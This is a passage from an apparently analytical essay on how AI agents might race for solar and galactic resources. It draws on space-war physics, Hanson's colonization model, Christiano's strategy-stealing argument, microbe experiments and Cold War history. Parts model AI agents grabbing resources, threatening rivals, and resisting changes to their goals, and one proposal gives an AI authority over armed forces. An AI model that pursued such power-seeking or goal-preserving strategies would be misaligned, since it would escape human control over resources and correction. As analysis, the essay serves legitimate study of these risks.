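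The fear of losing everything can start a race even between agents that do not want the resources. Armstrong and Sandberg describe civilisations that would all be content to leave the universe empty, but worry that another might take it and use it against them. Each knows the others are reasoning the same way. Since claiming the universe requires so few resources, each does best to claim it first, if only by stationing machines everywhere to stop anyone else from building.

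This is a better reason to expect a race than a desire to win, because it applies even to agents with modest goals. It is stronger still because probes take few resources. But it rests on the assumptions that no agent can prove it will hold back, and that rivals could eventually use whatever an agent leaves unclaimed to harm it. A rival's distant galaxies would not threaten an agent that was certain its own holdings would stay safe.

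### War between galaxies

Whether holdings would stay safe depends partly on physics. In November 2025 Millidge argued that war between galaxies strongly favours the defender, using the example of equally advanced civilisations controlling the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light years apart. The anonymous review *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* disputes much of Millidge's physics but says the conclusion is probably right.

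**Lasers** give no warning, because nothing travels faster than light. But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars move predictably enough to hit, but a habitat that changes course at random could be anywhere in a huge volume by then. 80,000 Hours' *War in space* compares finding it to looking for a needle in a haystack as big as a galaxy.

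The review objects that a laser beam spreads out as it travels. Millidge expected a laser a few thousand kilometres wide to be enough to hit a spot a few hundred kilometres across. The review puts the necessary width at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres, but its own formula gives a smaller figure. The radius of the spot is

r = 1.22 λL / D

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the laser. For a spot with a radius of 300 kilometres and a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre, D is about 10¹¹ metres, or two thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. That is still tens of thousands of times wider than Millidge assumed. A solid array of that width would have about a sixth of the area of a full Dyson swarm, so a civilisation with billions of swarms could build one, but not cheaply.

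The review also points out that lasers spread across a galaxy could not coordinate during a battle, because signals between them would take thousands of years. The lasers could not switch quickly to new targets, but they could still carry out a first strike on a timetable agreed long before.

**Projectiles** can correct their aim as they approach, so they are a greater danger to moving habitats. But they are slower than light. A projectile launched from Andromeda at 90% of light speed arrives about 280,000 years after the light from its launch. The defender can push it off course instead of destroying it, for instance by using a laser to boil material off one side.

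According to the review, this push would take a lot of energy, about 10²⁰ joules to move a billion-kilogram projectile aside by 100 kilometres in its last 4,000 seconds. But the attacker would have used more than 10²⁶ joules to launch it, so the defender needs only about a millionth as much energy. The defender must detect the projectile first, though, and an attacker could send swarms of small, cold ones that are hard to see.

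**Invasion ships** have to slow down. According to the review, they can do this without fuel by using a magnetic field to push against the thin gas between galaxies, as the probes in *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* do. Millidge thought that they would need to carry fuel and that their exhaust would give them away. Magnetic braking would still be visible from far away, and the ships would arrive in a galaxy where the defender already controlled the factories and materials.

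Some of the defences are weaker than Millidge suggested. Millidge proposed hiding important equipment behind black holes, but their gravity bends light around them and can focus it on whatever is behind. Scattering a civilisation into billions of habitats does not hide it, because together they give off as much heat as the civilisation did before. It does make the habitats harder to hit, because an attacker detecting their heat sees where they were millions of years ago.

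The review's most important objection is that Millidge assumes two equal opponents. A mature civilisation might easily defeat a young one that had only just reached its galaxy. Millidge allows for this, and also for an attacker that hates its enemy enough to fight even if war leaves it worse off. Otherwise, an attacker would do better not to fight. Even an agent that wanted only to make paperclips would make more of them by using its own galaxy than by putting its energy into conquering another.

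The case for defence is fairly strong for two established civilisations under known physics, because it rests mainly on distance and the speed of light. It also implies that an agent that arrives late can't later gain the resources it missed.

### War inside one solar system

Much of the defender's advantage disappears at short range. The table shows how old an attacker's information would be when its laser beam arrived, how far a speed change of one metre a second would have moved the target by then, and how much warning a defender would get of a projectile travelling at 90% of light speed.

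| Distance between the two sides | Age of laser's aiming information | Target's drift | Warning of projectile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 light minutes | 1 hour | 3.6 km | 3 minutes |
| 10 light years | 20 years | 630,000 km | 1.1 years |
| 2.5 million light years | 5 million years | 160 billion km | 280,000 years |

An attacker in the solar system would rarely have room to accelerate a projectile to such a speed, so warnings would usually be longer than three minutes. But its lasers would work very well. By the review's formula, a laser one kilometre wide would make a spot with a radius of only 660 metres 30 light minutes away.

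A Dyson swarm would be easy to destroy with lasers. Suppose A and B each own half of the swarm that Armstrong and Sandberg describe. If A turned a third of its sunlight into laser beams, it could deliver about 3 kilowatts to every square metre of B's collectors. Vaporising a square metre of thin iron takes roughly 30 million joules, so A could destroy B's half in about three hours, or in a little over a day if B's mirrors reflected 90% of the light. B would notice within minutes and could do the same to A. Peace would depend on the fear of retaliation, which would be weak for an agent with 80 times as many collectors as its rival.

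Millidge also thinks attack and defence are much more evenly matched within a galaxy or between neighbouring stars, with a small advantage for defence. Stone is more optimistic about defence once both star systems have Dyson swarms, and guesses that a defender could hold off an attacker using a fifth as much energy. Neither estimate covers two swarms around the same star.

Satellites around the Earth offer some evidence on the other side. Inkstick's *With Starlink Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that constellations of thousands of satellites have shifted the balance towards defence. Such a network can lose many satellites and keep working because it needs only enough of them to relay messages. A Dyson swarm, however, loses power with every collector it loses.

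Holdings are therefore least certain to be secure around the Sun, where the race would begin. If two agents could destroy each other's collectors but not each other, the realist reasons for fearing a rival's growth would still apply in full. By the time distance made their holdings safe, the agents might already have settled who would get most of the stars.

### Rules that would fix shares for good

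In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, written for Forethought, MacAskill suggested that the first division of the stars could be final if defence permanently had the advantage over attack. The rule for allocating star systems would then fix each agent's share.

Under finders keepers, B wins almost the whole galaxy in the overtaking example because its probes are one percentage point faster, even though A had the idea first and might be richer. A small technical disadvantage at one moment in history could marginalise the losing agent.

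If star systems were auctioned, each agent's share would depend heavily on the date. Suppose the two agents from the first section, which grow at 10% and 20% a year, spent everything they had on star systems. The slower one would get half of them if the auction were held at the start, 30% after ten years and 15% after twenty. The faster agent would therefore want to postpone the auction, while the slower one would want it immediately.

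Reserving half of the galaxies for each agent would end the race to claim them, but somebody would have to enforce the agreement for millions of years while too far away to ask for instructions.

MacAskill thinks two countries could train an advanced AI system to enforce a treaty between them, keep copies of it in many places and give it authority over their armed forces. As the system learned and changed, they could reload the original version to check that its successors still had the same aim. Each country would also need proof that all the other's military and police AI systems obeyed the treaty, which would require a much better understanding of how such systems work internally. If the treaty divided the stars between them, copies of the enforcing system could travel with every probe.

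A leader that expected to win most of the stars would need a reason to sign an agreement to share them. MacAskill argues that, for a country racing to build advanced AI, 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. This is true for most people and governments, which gain less from each additional share. But an agent that valued every galaxy equally would be indifferent, since both options give it 80% on average. It would sign only if the agreement had another benefit, such as saving the resources it would use in the race or avoiding the risk of a war around the Sun.

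*How to Make the Future Better* favours delaying the whole decision. Forethought's proposals include bans on large claims, a requirement for international approval before anyone leaves the solar system to acquire resources, and rules that take effect once the space economy reaches 1% of the Earth's. That last threshold could leave little time, because space industry would overtake the Earth's economy less than seven years after reaching 1% if it doubled every year, and less than seven months after if it doubled every month.

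MacAskill also recommends temporary agreements, because nobody yet knows how space should be divided. The precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite network. Its members began with an interim agreement, started to negotiate a permanent one five years later and brought it into force four years after that. The interim agreement helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

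Temporary terms would suit a faster-growing agent better than a slower one, because the gap between them would have widened by each renegotiation. Delgado-Vega and Lee's model suggests that both might spend the time between negotiations preparing to fight over shares. A slower agent would be safer with a permanent division agreed before the first launch.

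## What an agent loses by not putting everything into growth

An agent that wants anything besides expansion, such as happy lives or scientific knowledge, has to use resources on it that could have made the agent larger. How much growth it gives up depends on when it diverts those resources. Armstrong and Sandberg's machines need about 55 doublings to turn one square kilometre of solar collectors into a swarm around the Sun. Suppose two agents start building at the same moment with equally good machines. One reinvests all its output, while the other diverts a fixed percentage to other purposes until the two agents have used up all the sunlight.

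| Output diverted during the race | Diverting agent's final share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 41% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 2% |

An agent that diverts 10% of its resources from growth falls five and a half doublings behind its rival, which ends up 45 times as large. Once the swarm is complete, the same diversion doesn't reduce the agent's share, provided each agent's holdings are safe. An agent could therefore lose very little by expanding first and diverting resources later, unless its goals slow it down from the start or the race never ends.

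### Why the fastest colonists might set the pace

The economist Robin Hanson described a race that goes on for a very long time. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonists who spread from star to star through places with usable resources, which he calls "oases". A "seed" lands at an oasis and builds a colony. The colony grows for s years and then launches seeds of its own, which fly x light years at speed v. One generation takes

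T = s + x/v

years, so the colonists advance x/T light years per year. The average number of new colonies that each colony founds is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is what the colony has to spend after s years, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip.

If G is above 1 at the frontier, colonists there have more offspring than their line needs to survive. Some can launch earlier or fly further, which lowers G but lets them advance faster. As long as their G stays at 1 or more, their line survives and pulls ahead of the others. Other colonists can then overtake them in the same way, until G has fallen to 1 and nobody can go faster without dying out.

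Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new colony can launch one seed immediately, and that the number it can launch grows tenfold for every 20 years it waits. Each flight covers 50 light years at half the speed of light, and one seed in 100 survives.

| Wait before launch | Seeds launched | New colonies | Years per generation | Speed of advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 1,000 | 10 | 160 | 31% of light speed |
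| 40 years | 100 | 1 | 140 | 36% of light speed |
| 20 years | 10 | 0.1 | 120 | The line dies out |

The colonists who wait 40 years spread fastest, even though they lose 99 of their 100 seeds. At 4,000 light years from home, they are 1,600 years ahead of those who wait 60. They could then switch to the slower strategy and have time for ten generations, or in principle ten billion colonies, before their rivals arrived.

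Frontier colonists would also spend enormous amounts of resources on small improvements. If only one seed in a trillion would survive a trip, halving the danger per light year would raise the survival rate to one in a million, so each tougher seed would be worth a million ordinary ones.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Collecting most of a star's light or mass might take too long to interest colonists at the frontier, and those who fell behind would hurry to catch up instead of staying to build something lasting. A slower wave of colonists might then live on what the first wave left, although Hanson notes that it would reach less than half the volume if it travelled at less than 79% of the first wave's speed. So a slow agent could still get the leftovers if nobody stayed behind to guard them.

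### How much of this applies to two AI agents

Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in empty star systems, so whoever lands first keeps the system. He also assumes that technology has stopped changing and that colonies act independently, with values that vary or can change. He then considers the frontier after selection has removed every slower strategy.

Selection takes many generations to do this. After one generation in the example, the hurried colonists hold one new system, on average, and the patient ones hold nine or ten. If probes can fly directly to their targets, as Armstrong and Sandberg propose, the whole race may last only one or two generations. AI agents that copy themselves accurately would also produce fewer colonies with new values for selection to act on.

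Hanson also does not estimate what fraction of all resources the colonists would burn, and his model is consistent with either a large loss or a tiny one. Two agents that own only the solar system can burn at most the solar system to reach billions of other stars, which would be a tiny share of the total. The losses become large only if colonies keep burning most of what they reach in order to get further.

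Hanson finds that if the danger per light year is constant, even colonists who care only about the frontier should stay at an oasis until its growth begins to slow. An agent with a fast-growing economy around the Sun might therefore do best to keep building there, whatever its long-term goals.

### Expanding first and spending later

An agent with goals besides growth could expand as fast as its rivals and postpone those goals until the race is over. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* traces this idea to Carl Shulman, who in 2012 compared two civilisations that begin to colonise the universe at about the same time. One wants to fill it with good lives, and the other wants only to expand.

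Shulman's first civilisation sends out the same kind of probe as its rival, but with extra instructions about what to do when there is nothing left to claim. These might add only a billionth to the huge amount of technical information a probe already needs, and that information is a small part of the probe's mass. Shulman put the resulting loss of speed at around one part in a trillion. After the rival's probe has travelled 10 billion light years, the slower probe is a hundredth of a light year behind and arrives less than four days later.

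If the first to land keeps everything, a probe that is four days late loses as much as one that is 4,000 years late. Shulman answered that chance would outweigh such a small difference, since probes hit dust and make detours. The table shows how much arrival times must vary for his argument to hold. It assumes that both sides send a probe to every distant galaxy, and that each arrival time varies randomly around its average with the standard deviation shown.

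| Loss of speed | Average delay after 10 billion light years | Share won if arrivals vary by 1 year | Share won if arrivals vary by 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion | 4 days | 49.7% | 50% |
| One in a billion | 10 years | Almost none | 49.7% |
| One in a million | 10,000 years | Almost none | Almost none |

The estimate holds up if the extra cargo is only data, but not if the agent's goals require heavier probes, such as ones that carry living people. It also depends on the race having an end, which it does because only a limited number of galaxies are within reach. Over a trillion trillion light years, a loss of one part in a trillion would leave the slower side a trillion light years behind, but the race stops long before that.

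Keeping up would still be wasteful if burning a galaxy's resources made the next probes faster. The civilisation that wants good lives would have to burn them too, so it would keep its share of a smaller total. Shulman expected this waste to fall as the universe filled up, because a colony at the edge of the reachable region has no reason to burn resources to go further.

The argument depends more on the agent's patience than on the weight of its instructions. According to the first table, the agent would lose most of its share if it diverted 5% of output while the agents were still dividing the Sun's energy, but almost none from carrying the data in its probes. It also has to keep its goals intact while it waits. Shulman thought this would be much easier for computers than for living things, because a machine can compare several copies of its instructions and correct any errors.

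### Copying a rival's strategy

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano turned this reasoning into what he called the strategy-stealing assumption. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, explains it with a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, and an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Both can gather resources in the same way and need to act differently only at the end, when they decide what to make with them.

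Suppose agents with good goals hold 99% of all resources and a rival holds 1%. The first group can divide itself into 99 parts, each as large as the rival and able to do whatever it does. If the rival had a way of turning 1% into 5%, the other 99 could use it too, but they can't all end up with 5%. With equal abilities and a fixed total, each should expect to keep 1%. This is called strategy-stealing, after a similar argument in game theory, which shows that the second player in some symmetric games can't have a winning strategy because the first player could copy it.

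Christiano did not think the assumption was exactly true and listed eleven ways it could fail. Some goals make it easier to gain influence. It is easier to train an AI to earn money than to exercise good judgement, because its trainers can check how much it earned. Institutions have the same difficulty, and a large group can organise more easily around a simple goal. It might also be easier to persuade people of some values than others.

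People also want things besides long-term influence, such as staying alive and taking part in public life without a rival's AI manipulating them. Carlsmith adds that an agent may refuse to lie or to use methods that cause suffering. It may also spend resources on ensuring that its successors share its values, while a rival that doesn't care about this keeps those resources. An agent can also gain an advantage by acting without reflection, even if it would regret its choices after thinking about them.

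The argument also assumes that one agent's gain is another's loss, but real rivals can shrink the total. For example, a small agent has little reason to help protect against a shared danger. Suppose protection takes 5 units of resources and saves 100. An agent with 90% of the resources saves 90 units of its own by providing it, while an agent with 1% saves only 1. The small agent can leave protection to the large one and grow faster in the meantime.

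### Threats and waste

Critics of the assumption argue that competition for space is too far from constant-sum for copying to work. An agent willing to ruin things can make threats that a more caring rival can't make in return. Suppose two agents, A and B, are about to divide 100 unclaimed star systems equally. B cares only about its own systems. A values each of its own at 1 unit and each of B's at half a unit, because it cares about the lives they will contain. B demands 60 systems and threatens to wreck 30 if A refuses, which would leave 35 for each.

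A loses 5 units if it gives in and 22.5 if it refuses and B carries out the threat, so it should give in if it thinks there is more than a 22% chance that B is serious. The same demand would be less effective coming from A. B would lose 10 units if it gave in and 15 if it refused and A carried out the threat, so it would hold out unless it thought the chance that A was serious was above 67%.

Waste can also reduce the total even if neither agent threatens the other. Suppose the two agents divide the 100 systems in proportion to what each spends in the race, which is the contest formula Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe, with m equal to 1. If each has spent the equivalent of c systems, spending one more unit wins an agent about 25/c more systems, so both keep spending until c reaches 25. Each still gets 50 systems, but together they have spent the equivalent of 50, half the value of the prize.

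Defenders of the assumption reply that agents who care mainly about the distant future are competing for resources whose total will be almost the same whoever wins. They expect little waste because a few fast probes would be enough. Under the contest formula, waste is this small only if extra spending makes little difference to the result. If m is 0.1, for example, each agent spends the equivalent of only 2.5 systems.

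Speed has strongly diminishing returns close to the speed of light, which supports the view that an agent loses little by not putting everything into growth. But an agent could also send more probes and try to win a fight at each destination before the first arrival has secured it. If probes can fly directly to their targets, the case for small losses looks somewhat better than the case for large ones, but neither side has worked out a full model.

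According to Carlsmith, two agents that both dislike burning resources can avoid this kind of waste by agreeing to slow down, which benefits both. The problem is harder with a "locust" that pursues growth for its own sake, because it has no reason to agree. If burning a galaxy makes its next probes 1% faster, it will burn the galaxy. Over the 2.5 million light years to Andromeda, probes near light speed would gain about 25,000 years from that 1%, which is easily enough to claim everything there. A rival that wants to use galaxies must either burn them too or arrive second.

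### What remains when nobody can be attacked

Some of the ways copying can fail depend on violence, so secure holdings would remove them. Security doesn't affect the others, which involve unclaimed resources or the agents' goals.

| Disadvantage | If existing holdings are completely secure |
|---|---|
| Having fragile people to protect | Mostly disappears |
| Caring about what a rival threatens to destroy | Remains for unclaimed resources |
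| Having goals that are hard to check or organise around | Remains |
| Refusing to deceive or exploit others | Remains wherever those methods speed growth |
| Stopping to reflect before expanding | Remains under finders keepers |
| Wanting to spend now | Remains until the race ends |
| Facing a rival that likes to burn resources | Remains for unclaimed resources |

Reserving part of the unclaimed resources for each agent would remove most of the remaining loss, but it would not help an agent that organises itself badly, which might still grow slowly and have little to offer in trade.

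The disadvantages also matter less for a single AI agent than for a human society. A society has to resolve arguments among its members and wait for them to decide what they want, but an AI agent with one settled goal does not. If the agent also cares about the distant future as much as the present, it loses little by postponing its spending.

Carlsmith thinks that the best futures would probably require rules to stop locust-like agents from arising or growing too powerful, which he finds alarming because such rules could require intense control over what anyone may create. The timing of these rules matters much more if agents are indestructible, because others could not remove a locust once it existed. They would have to stop anyone from building it or reserve resources before it spreads.

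### Fast and efficient microbes

Microbes can be used to test whether competition favours fast, wasteful growth. Cells store usable energy in a molecule called ATP, and many can make it from sugar either quickly or efficiently. In *Cooperation and competition in the evolution of ATP-producing pathways*, Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer (2001) used simulations and biochemical observations to argue that cells which make ATP quickly but wastefully can win when they share a food supply with others. Using food slowly and efficiently is a form of cooperation because it leaves more for everybody, and it may evolve where cells are spread out in space instead of mixed together.

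In baker's yeast, fermentation yields 2 units of ATP from each unit of sugar, while respiration, which uses oxygen, yields 32, according to *Food environments select microorganisms based on selfish energetic behavior*. A fermenting cell must therefore consume sugar more than 16 times as fast as a respiring cell to make ATP faster. In the table, it consumes sugar 24 times as fast, the two types start in equal numbers with 100 units of sugar, and their numbers don't grow while the sugar lasts.

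| Food supply | ATP made by fermenting cells | ATP made by respiring cells | Respiring cells' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both types share 100 units | 192 | 128 | 40% |
| Each type has its own 50 units | 100 | 1,600 | 94% |

If both types respired, they would make 3,200 units of ATP from the shared sugar instead of 320. The fermenting cells waste nine tenths of the possible total and still do better than their rivals. When each type has its own food, the fermenting cells' waste reduces only their own ATP.

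Researchers have tested the second case by putting bacteria into tiny droplets, each with its own supply of nutrients. *Double emulsions as a high-throughput enrichment and isolation platform for slower-growing microbes* describes such an experiment with two strains of *Lactococcus lactis*. When sugar is plentiful, the normal strain gets 2 units of ATP from each unit of sugar. The other strain, a mutant, always gets 3 but grows more slowly. The mutant became more common each time the researchers transferred the bacteria to fresh droplets.

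The normal strain already does something like what Shulman proposed, switching to the more efficient process when sugar becomes scarce. Its share still fell in the droplets, presumably because it had wasted sugar before switching. For the same reason, an agent with a reserved portion of resources would be making a mistake if it raced first.

Later work on other species has given less clear results. *Selection for Cell Yield Does Not Reduce Overflow Metabolism in Escherichia coli* describes an experiment that grew *E. coli* in droplets, which kept food private. As expected, this favoured a higher yield, and a mutant emerged that produced more cells from its food. But the mutant kept up the apparently wasteful release of acetate, a waste product, producing just as much for each unit of sugar it consumed.

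The trade-off between growth speed and efficiency isn't universal. *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* cites yeast that evolved to grow faster during long cultivation but produced less biomass per unit of food. However, *An integrative approach to understanding microbial diversity* notes that other studies have not found this trade-off. It also reports that fast-growing yeast and efficient yeast can coexist when conditions change with the seasons, so the fast type doesn't always drive out the efficient one.

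One reason for the mixed results may be that respiration needs much more protein than fermentation. *The Warburg Effect is the result of faster ATP production by glycolysis* estimates that, for the same weight of protein, cells generally make ATP faster by glycolysis, the simpler process that fermentation relies on, than by respiration. A method that wastes sugar can therefore be a good use of protein. Similarly, an AI agent that wasted sunlight might be making good use of scarce chips or time, and a rival would be wrong to assume that it was growing inefficiently.

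These experiments are good evidence that ownership affects which kind of growth wins. Shared food corresponds to unclaimed resources under finders keepers, and a droplet corresponds to a reserved portion. The experiments are much weaker evidence about what AI agents would do. The researchers kept the droplets separate and supplied fresh food, whereas AI agents would have to divide resources and enforce the division themselves. Bacteria also can't foresee that their food will run out, or agree to eat more slowly.

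### Whether strong defence would protect other values

Assadi asks how people might avoid an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were less well nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more disease, but their land fed more people. When the two fought over land, the farmers tended to win, and over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer.

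A world government could stop this kind of competition, and so could strong agreements between many parties. Assadi considers strong defence a third possibility, since a group that nobody can conquer can live in an uncompetitive way. He argues that it is hard to see how anyone could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of the three. If so, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong agreements) × P(no strong defence)

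where the second and third probabilities assume that the earlier safeguards are missing. With invented values of 70%, 60% and 50%, the result is 21%. Someone who was 95% sure of strong defence would get 2.1%.

The true probability could be higher, because a safeguard may exist and still fail. An agent that competes first and turns to its values later, as Shulman suggested, may have changed by then. Assadi imagines digital minds that copy and modify themselves to work better, and gradually lose whatever doesn't help them compete. Strong defence would protect the values that survived the race, which might not be the agent's original ones. An agent that regularly checked itself against an earlier version, as MacAskill proposed for a treaty-enforcing AI, would have a good chance of keeping its values, but it would have to resist changes that made it more competitive.

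Defence does even less to preserve an agent's share. Assadi suggests that the Andamanese, who live on islands in the Indian Ocean, may have kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them before ocean navigation improved. Some still live by hunting and gathering. The sea protected what they had while farmers took nearly all the good land on the continents.

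## Historical rivalries over growth and territory

States and settlers have often raced for growth or land. None was indestructible, but some were in little danger from their rivals. By the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union each expected an all-out attack on the other to be suicidal. The United States and Japan had no prospect of war in the 1980s. American settlers raced one another for land under laws that forbade seizing a neighbour's plot.

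### Overtaking the American economy

In *Khrushchev Report to 20th Congress of CPSU* (1956), the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev used a table of industrial output, with 1929 set at 100, to show that his country was winning its contest with capitalism. The congress, a meeting of the ruling Communist Party, resolved to overtake the richest capitalist countries in output per head through peaceful economic competition.

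| | 1929 | 1937 | 1946 | 1950 | 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 100 | 429 | 466 | 1,082 | 2,049 |
| United States | 100 | 103 | 153 | 190 | 234 |

These figures imply average growth of about 12% a year for Soviet industry and 3% for American industry. Starting in 1929 makes the comparison more favorable to the Soviet Union, because that was an American boom year just before the Great Depression. From 1950 to 1955, American industry grew by more than 4% a year. Western economists who made their own estimates found that official Soviet statistics also overstated growth.

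In 1961 Khrushchev pledged that Soviet industry would pass the then-current level of American output within ten years and far exceed it within twenty. The CIA's *Economic Implications of Khrushchev's Speech on the Party Program* put Soviet industrial output at about 42% of the American level at the end of 1960. The agency calculated that Soviet industry would reach America's 1960 level by 1970 if the plan succeeded.

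That would have required growth of about 9% a year, and the United States would have kept growing too. At 4.5% a year, a rate the CIA considered, American output would have been 55% higher by 1970. Soviet industry would then have reached only 64% of the American level and would not have caught up until about 1981.

Some Western economists also expected the Soviet Union to catch up. In his 1961 textbook, Paul Samuelson estimated Soviet output at about half of America's and forecast that it would overtake America's between 1984 and 1997, according to Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010). Later editions repeated the analysis with later dates, and by 1980 the range was 2002 to 2012.

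Levy and Peart (2011), in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, found that textbooks between 1960 and 1980 described the Soviet economy as growing faster than the American one while leaving the ratio of the two economies unchanged. The two claims could not both have been true for twenty years. To get from half of American output to all of it, the Soviet economy had to grow faster than the American one by about three percentage points a year to catch up by 1984, or about two points to catch up by 1997. Either lead would have brought it to between 72% and 89% of American output by 1980. Levy and Peart attribute the textbooks' optimism partly to an assumption that economies use their resources efficiently, whatever their institutions.

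The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated Soviet output at 35% of American output in 1950, 43% in 1973 and 34% in 1990, so the Soviet Union gained on the United States for two decades and then lost all of that gain. Simon, in *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition*, attributes the loss mainly to low efficiency. A planned economy could grow quickly by building factories and moving farm workers into them. Once it ran short of new workers, it had to get more out of each worker to keep growing quickly, and it did this badly.

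The Soviet slowdown is weak evidence that a fast-growing AI agent would also slow down, because an AI agent that could build its own labour force would not run short of workers. It is better evidence that a rival's growth is hard to forecast, since experts who could study the Soviet Union for decades still misjudged how long its faster growth would last. AI agents deciding whether to fear a rival would face the same difficulty.

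Khrushchev had reasons other than attacking anyone to want economic growth. Dozens of newly independent countries in Asia and Africa were choosing economic models and allies, and fast Soviet growth made the Soviet side more attractive. A country that chose one bloc was usually lost to the other, so this part of the contest was close to constant-sum. But growth also paid for weapons, and historians cannot cleanly separate the two motives.

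### Trading with a rival

From 1949 the United States and its allies limited exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. In *Economic Containment* (1992), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno distinguishes two policies that such a committee can follow. Economic warfare blocks anything that would help the rival's economy grow, while a strategic embargo blocks only goods with military uses. The United States at first favoured economic warfare. Its European allies had more trade to lose, and by the mid-1950s they had pushed CoCom towards a strategic embargo.

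American attempts to go further often failed because the Soviet Union had other suppliers. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, the United States restricted grain sales in 1980, and Argentina sold the Soviet Union grain instead. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Siberian gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to honour their contracts, and Washington dropped the ban within months. A National Academy of Sciences panel estimated in 1987 that the controls had also cost the American economy about $9 billion in 1985. Their effect on Soviet growth is much less clear, because central planning was slowing it anyway.

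Governments with more than one serious rival have usually been less willing to give up trade. Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, examined British trade with Germany before the First World War and American trade with Japan before the Second, and concluded that relative gains do not matter much when there are several great powers. Alliances among them can shift, so a state that refuses to trade with one rival may not end up any safer. Snidal likewise found that concern about relative gains weakens as the number of rivals grows. Liberman adds that a state must consider whether economic conflict will make its rival more dangerous. American companies supplied most of Japan's oil until the summer of 1941, and the embargo that ended those sales helped persuade Japan's leaders to go to war.

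States at war often keep trading with each other. *Sleeping with the Enemy* examines seven pairs of states since 1870 and finds that in most cases war had no significant effect on their trade. The explanation in *Trade in War* is that a government at war should ban a product if the enemy can quickly use it to gain an advantage on the battlefield and the ban would cost little revenue. It should keep selling products that the enemy could use only after the war, and products it could not stop selling without seriously damaging its own income.

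This rule would be hard for an indestructible agent to apply. Unlike a war, the rivalry between two such agents might never end, so the buyer could have unlimited time to turn any import into an advantage. The seller would have to judge whether that advantage would still matter when it came, or whether its own earnings would have grown into something more valuable by then.

### Why secure nuclear arsenals did not end the competition

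By the late 1960s both superpowers had a secure second strike, meaning that enough of their nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker. The staff of the American defence secretary Robert McNamara calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads would destroy about three quarters of Soviet industry, and that further warheads would add little. But the United States had about 31,000 nuclear weapons in 1967, and the Soviet Union later built up about 40,000. Stephen Schwartz and colleagues estimated in *Atomic Audit* (1998) that the American programme cost at least $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars.

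Robert Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that this competition made little sense. If neither side can protect itself from retaliation, neither can win a full-scale war, and a larger arsenal is of little use. Kenneth Waltz argued similarly in *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990) that a state that can retaliate has enough weapons and does not need to match whatever its rival builds. Both thought that leaders kept applying ideas from earlier wars to weapons that had made those ideas obsolete.

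Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that a secure second-strike capability is hard to build and that a rival can take it away. In an earlier article, *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they estimated that a warhead from an American submarine had a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and an 80% chance by 2017, mainly because accuracy had improved. If an enemy fired two such warheads at each of a country's 200 silos, about 166 silos would survive at the 1985 odds and about eight at the 2017 odds.

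Lieber and Press also point out that American leaders doubted the threat of a suicidal nuclear war would stop the Soviet Union from attacking an ally with conventional forces. They therefore wanted armies as well as nuclear weapons, and an economy that could pay for those armies.

In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green explains why the United States and the Soviet Union kept competing even as they signed arms-control treaties. American officials were unsure how stable the nuclear balance was, and they thought they could improve it. The Soviet Union was adding missiles quickly, while the United States was better at accuracy and at tracking submarines. Limiting the number of launchers therefore moved the competition towards areas where the United States had the advantage. Treaties between AI agents might do the same. If the agents agreed to limit the number of solar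 collectors, the one with better technology could still race to get more from each collector.

The two explanations have opposite implications for indestructible agents. If Green, Lieber and Press are right, the superpowers competed because their security could fail, and agents with reliable security might compete less. If Jervis and Waltz are right, both sides were safe but competed anyway, out of habit, misunderstanding and pressure from their armed forces and weapons makers. Agents that reasoned better than Cold War governments might avoid those mistakes, but agents trained on human writing or directed by human institutions might repeat them.

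American success at finding Soviet submarines, which were supposed to be the safest part of the arsenal, supports the first explanation. It shows that the contest over weapons had real military stakes, but it does not explain why Khrushchev pledged to overtake the American economy. He made his pledges before the Soviet Union had a secure second strike, so they are not evidence of how a secure state behaves. Once the Soviet arsenal was secure, the rivalry eased for a time. Trade between the two countries, much of it in grain, rose more than tenfold between 1971 and 1979, before the invasion of Afghanistan reversed the trend.

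Under nuclear deterrence, each superpower could destroy the other but held back because it would be destroyed in return. Each had to keep its threat of retaliation believable, which gave it a permanent reason to build weapons. An indestructible agent needs no such threat to survive. But fear of nuclear war also made both governments cautious in small disputes, and agents without that fear might take more risks over a mine or an orbit.

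Russia in the 1990s comes closer to the position of an indestructible agent that has fallen behind. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 for internal reasons, although nobody could have attacked it safely. Russia kept the nuclear arsenal, but by 1999 its output at market exchange rates was only about 2% of America's. It could not stop NATO from admitting three former Soviet allies that year or from bombing Serbia. Its weapons kept it safe from attack but gave it little influence. The decline was not permanent, partly because Russia still owned oil and gas that became much more valuable after 2000. An agent that had lost the chance to claim most unowned resources might have no such reserve.

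### America and Japan in the 1980s

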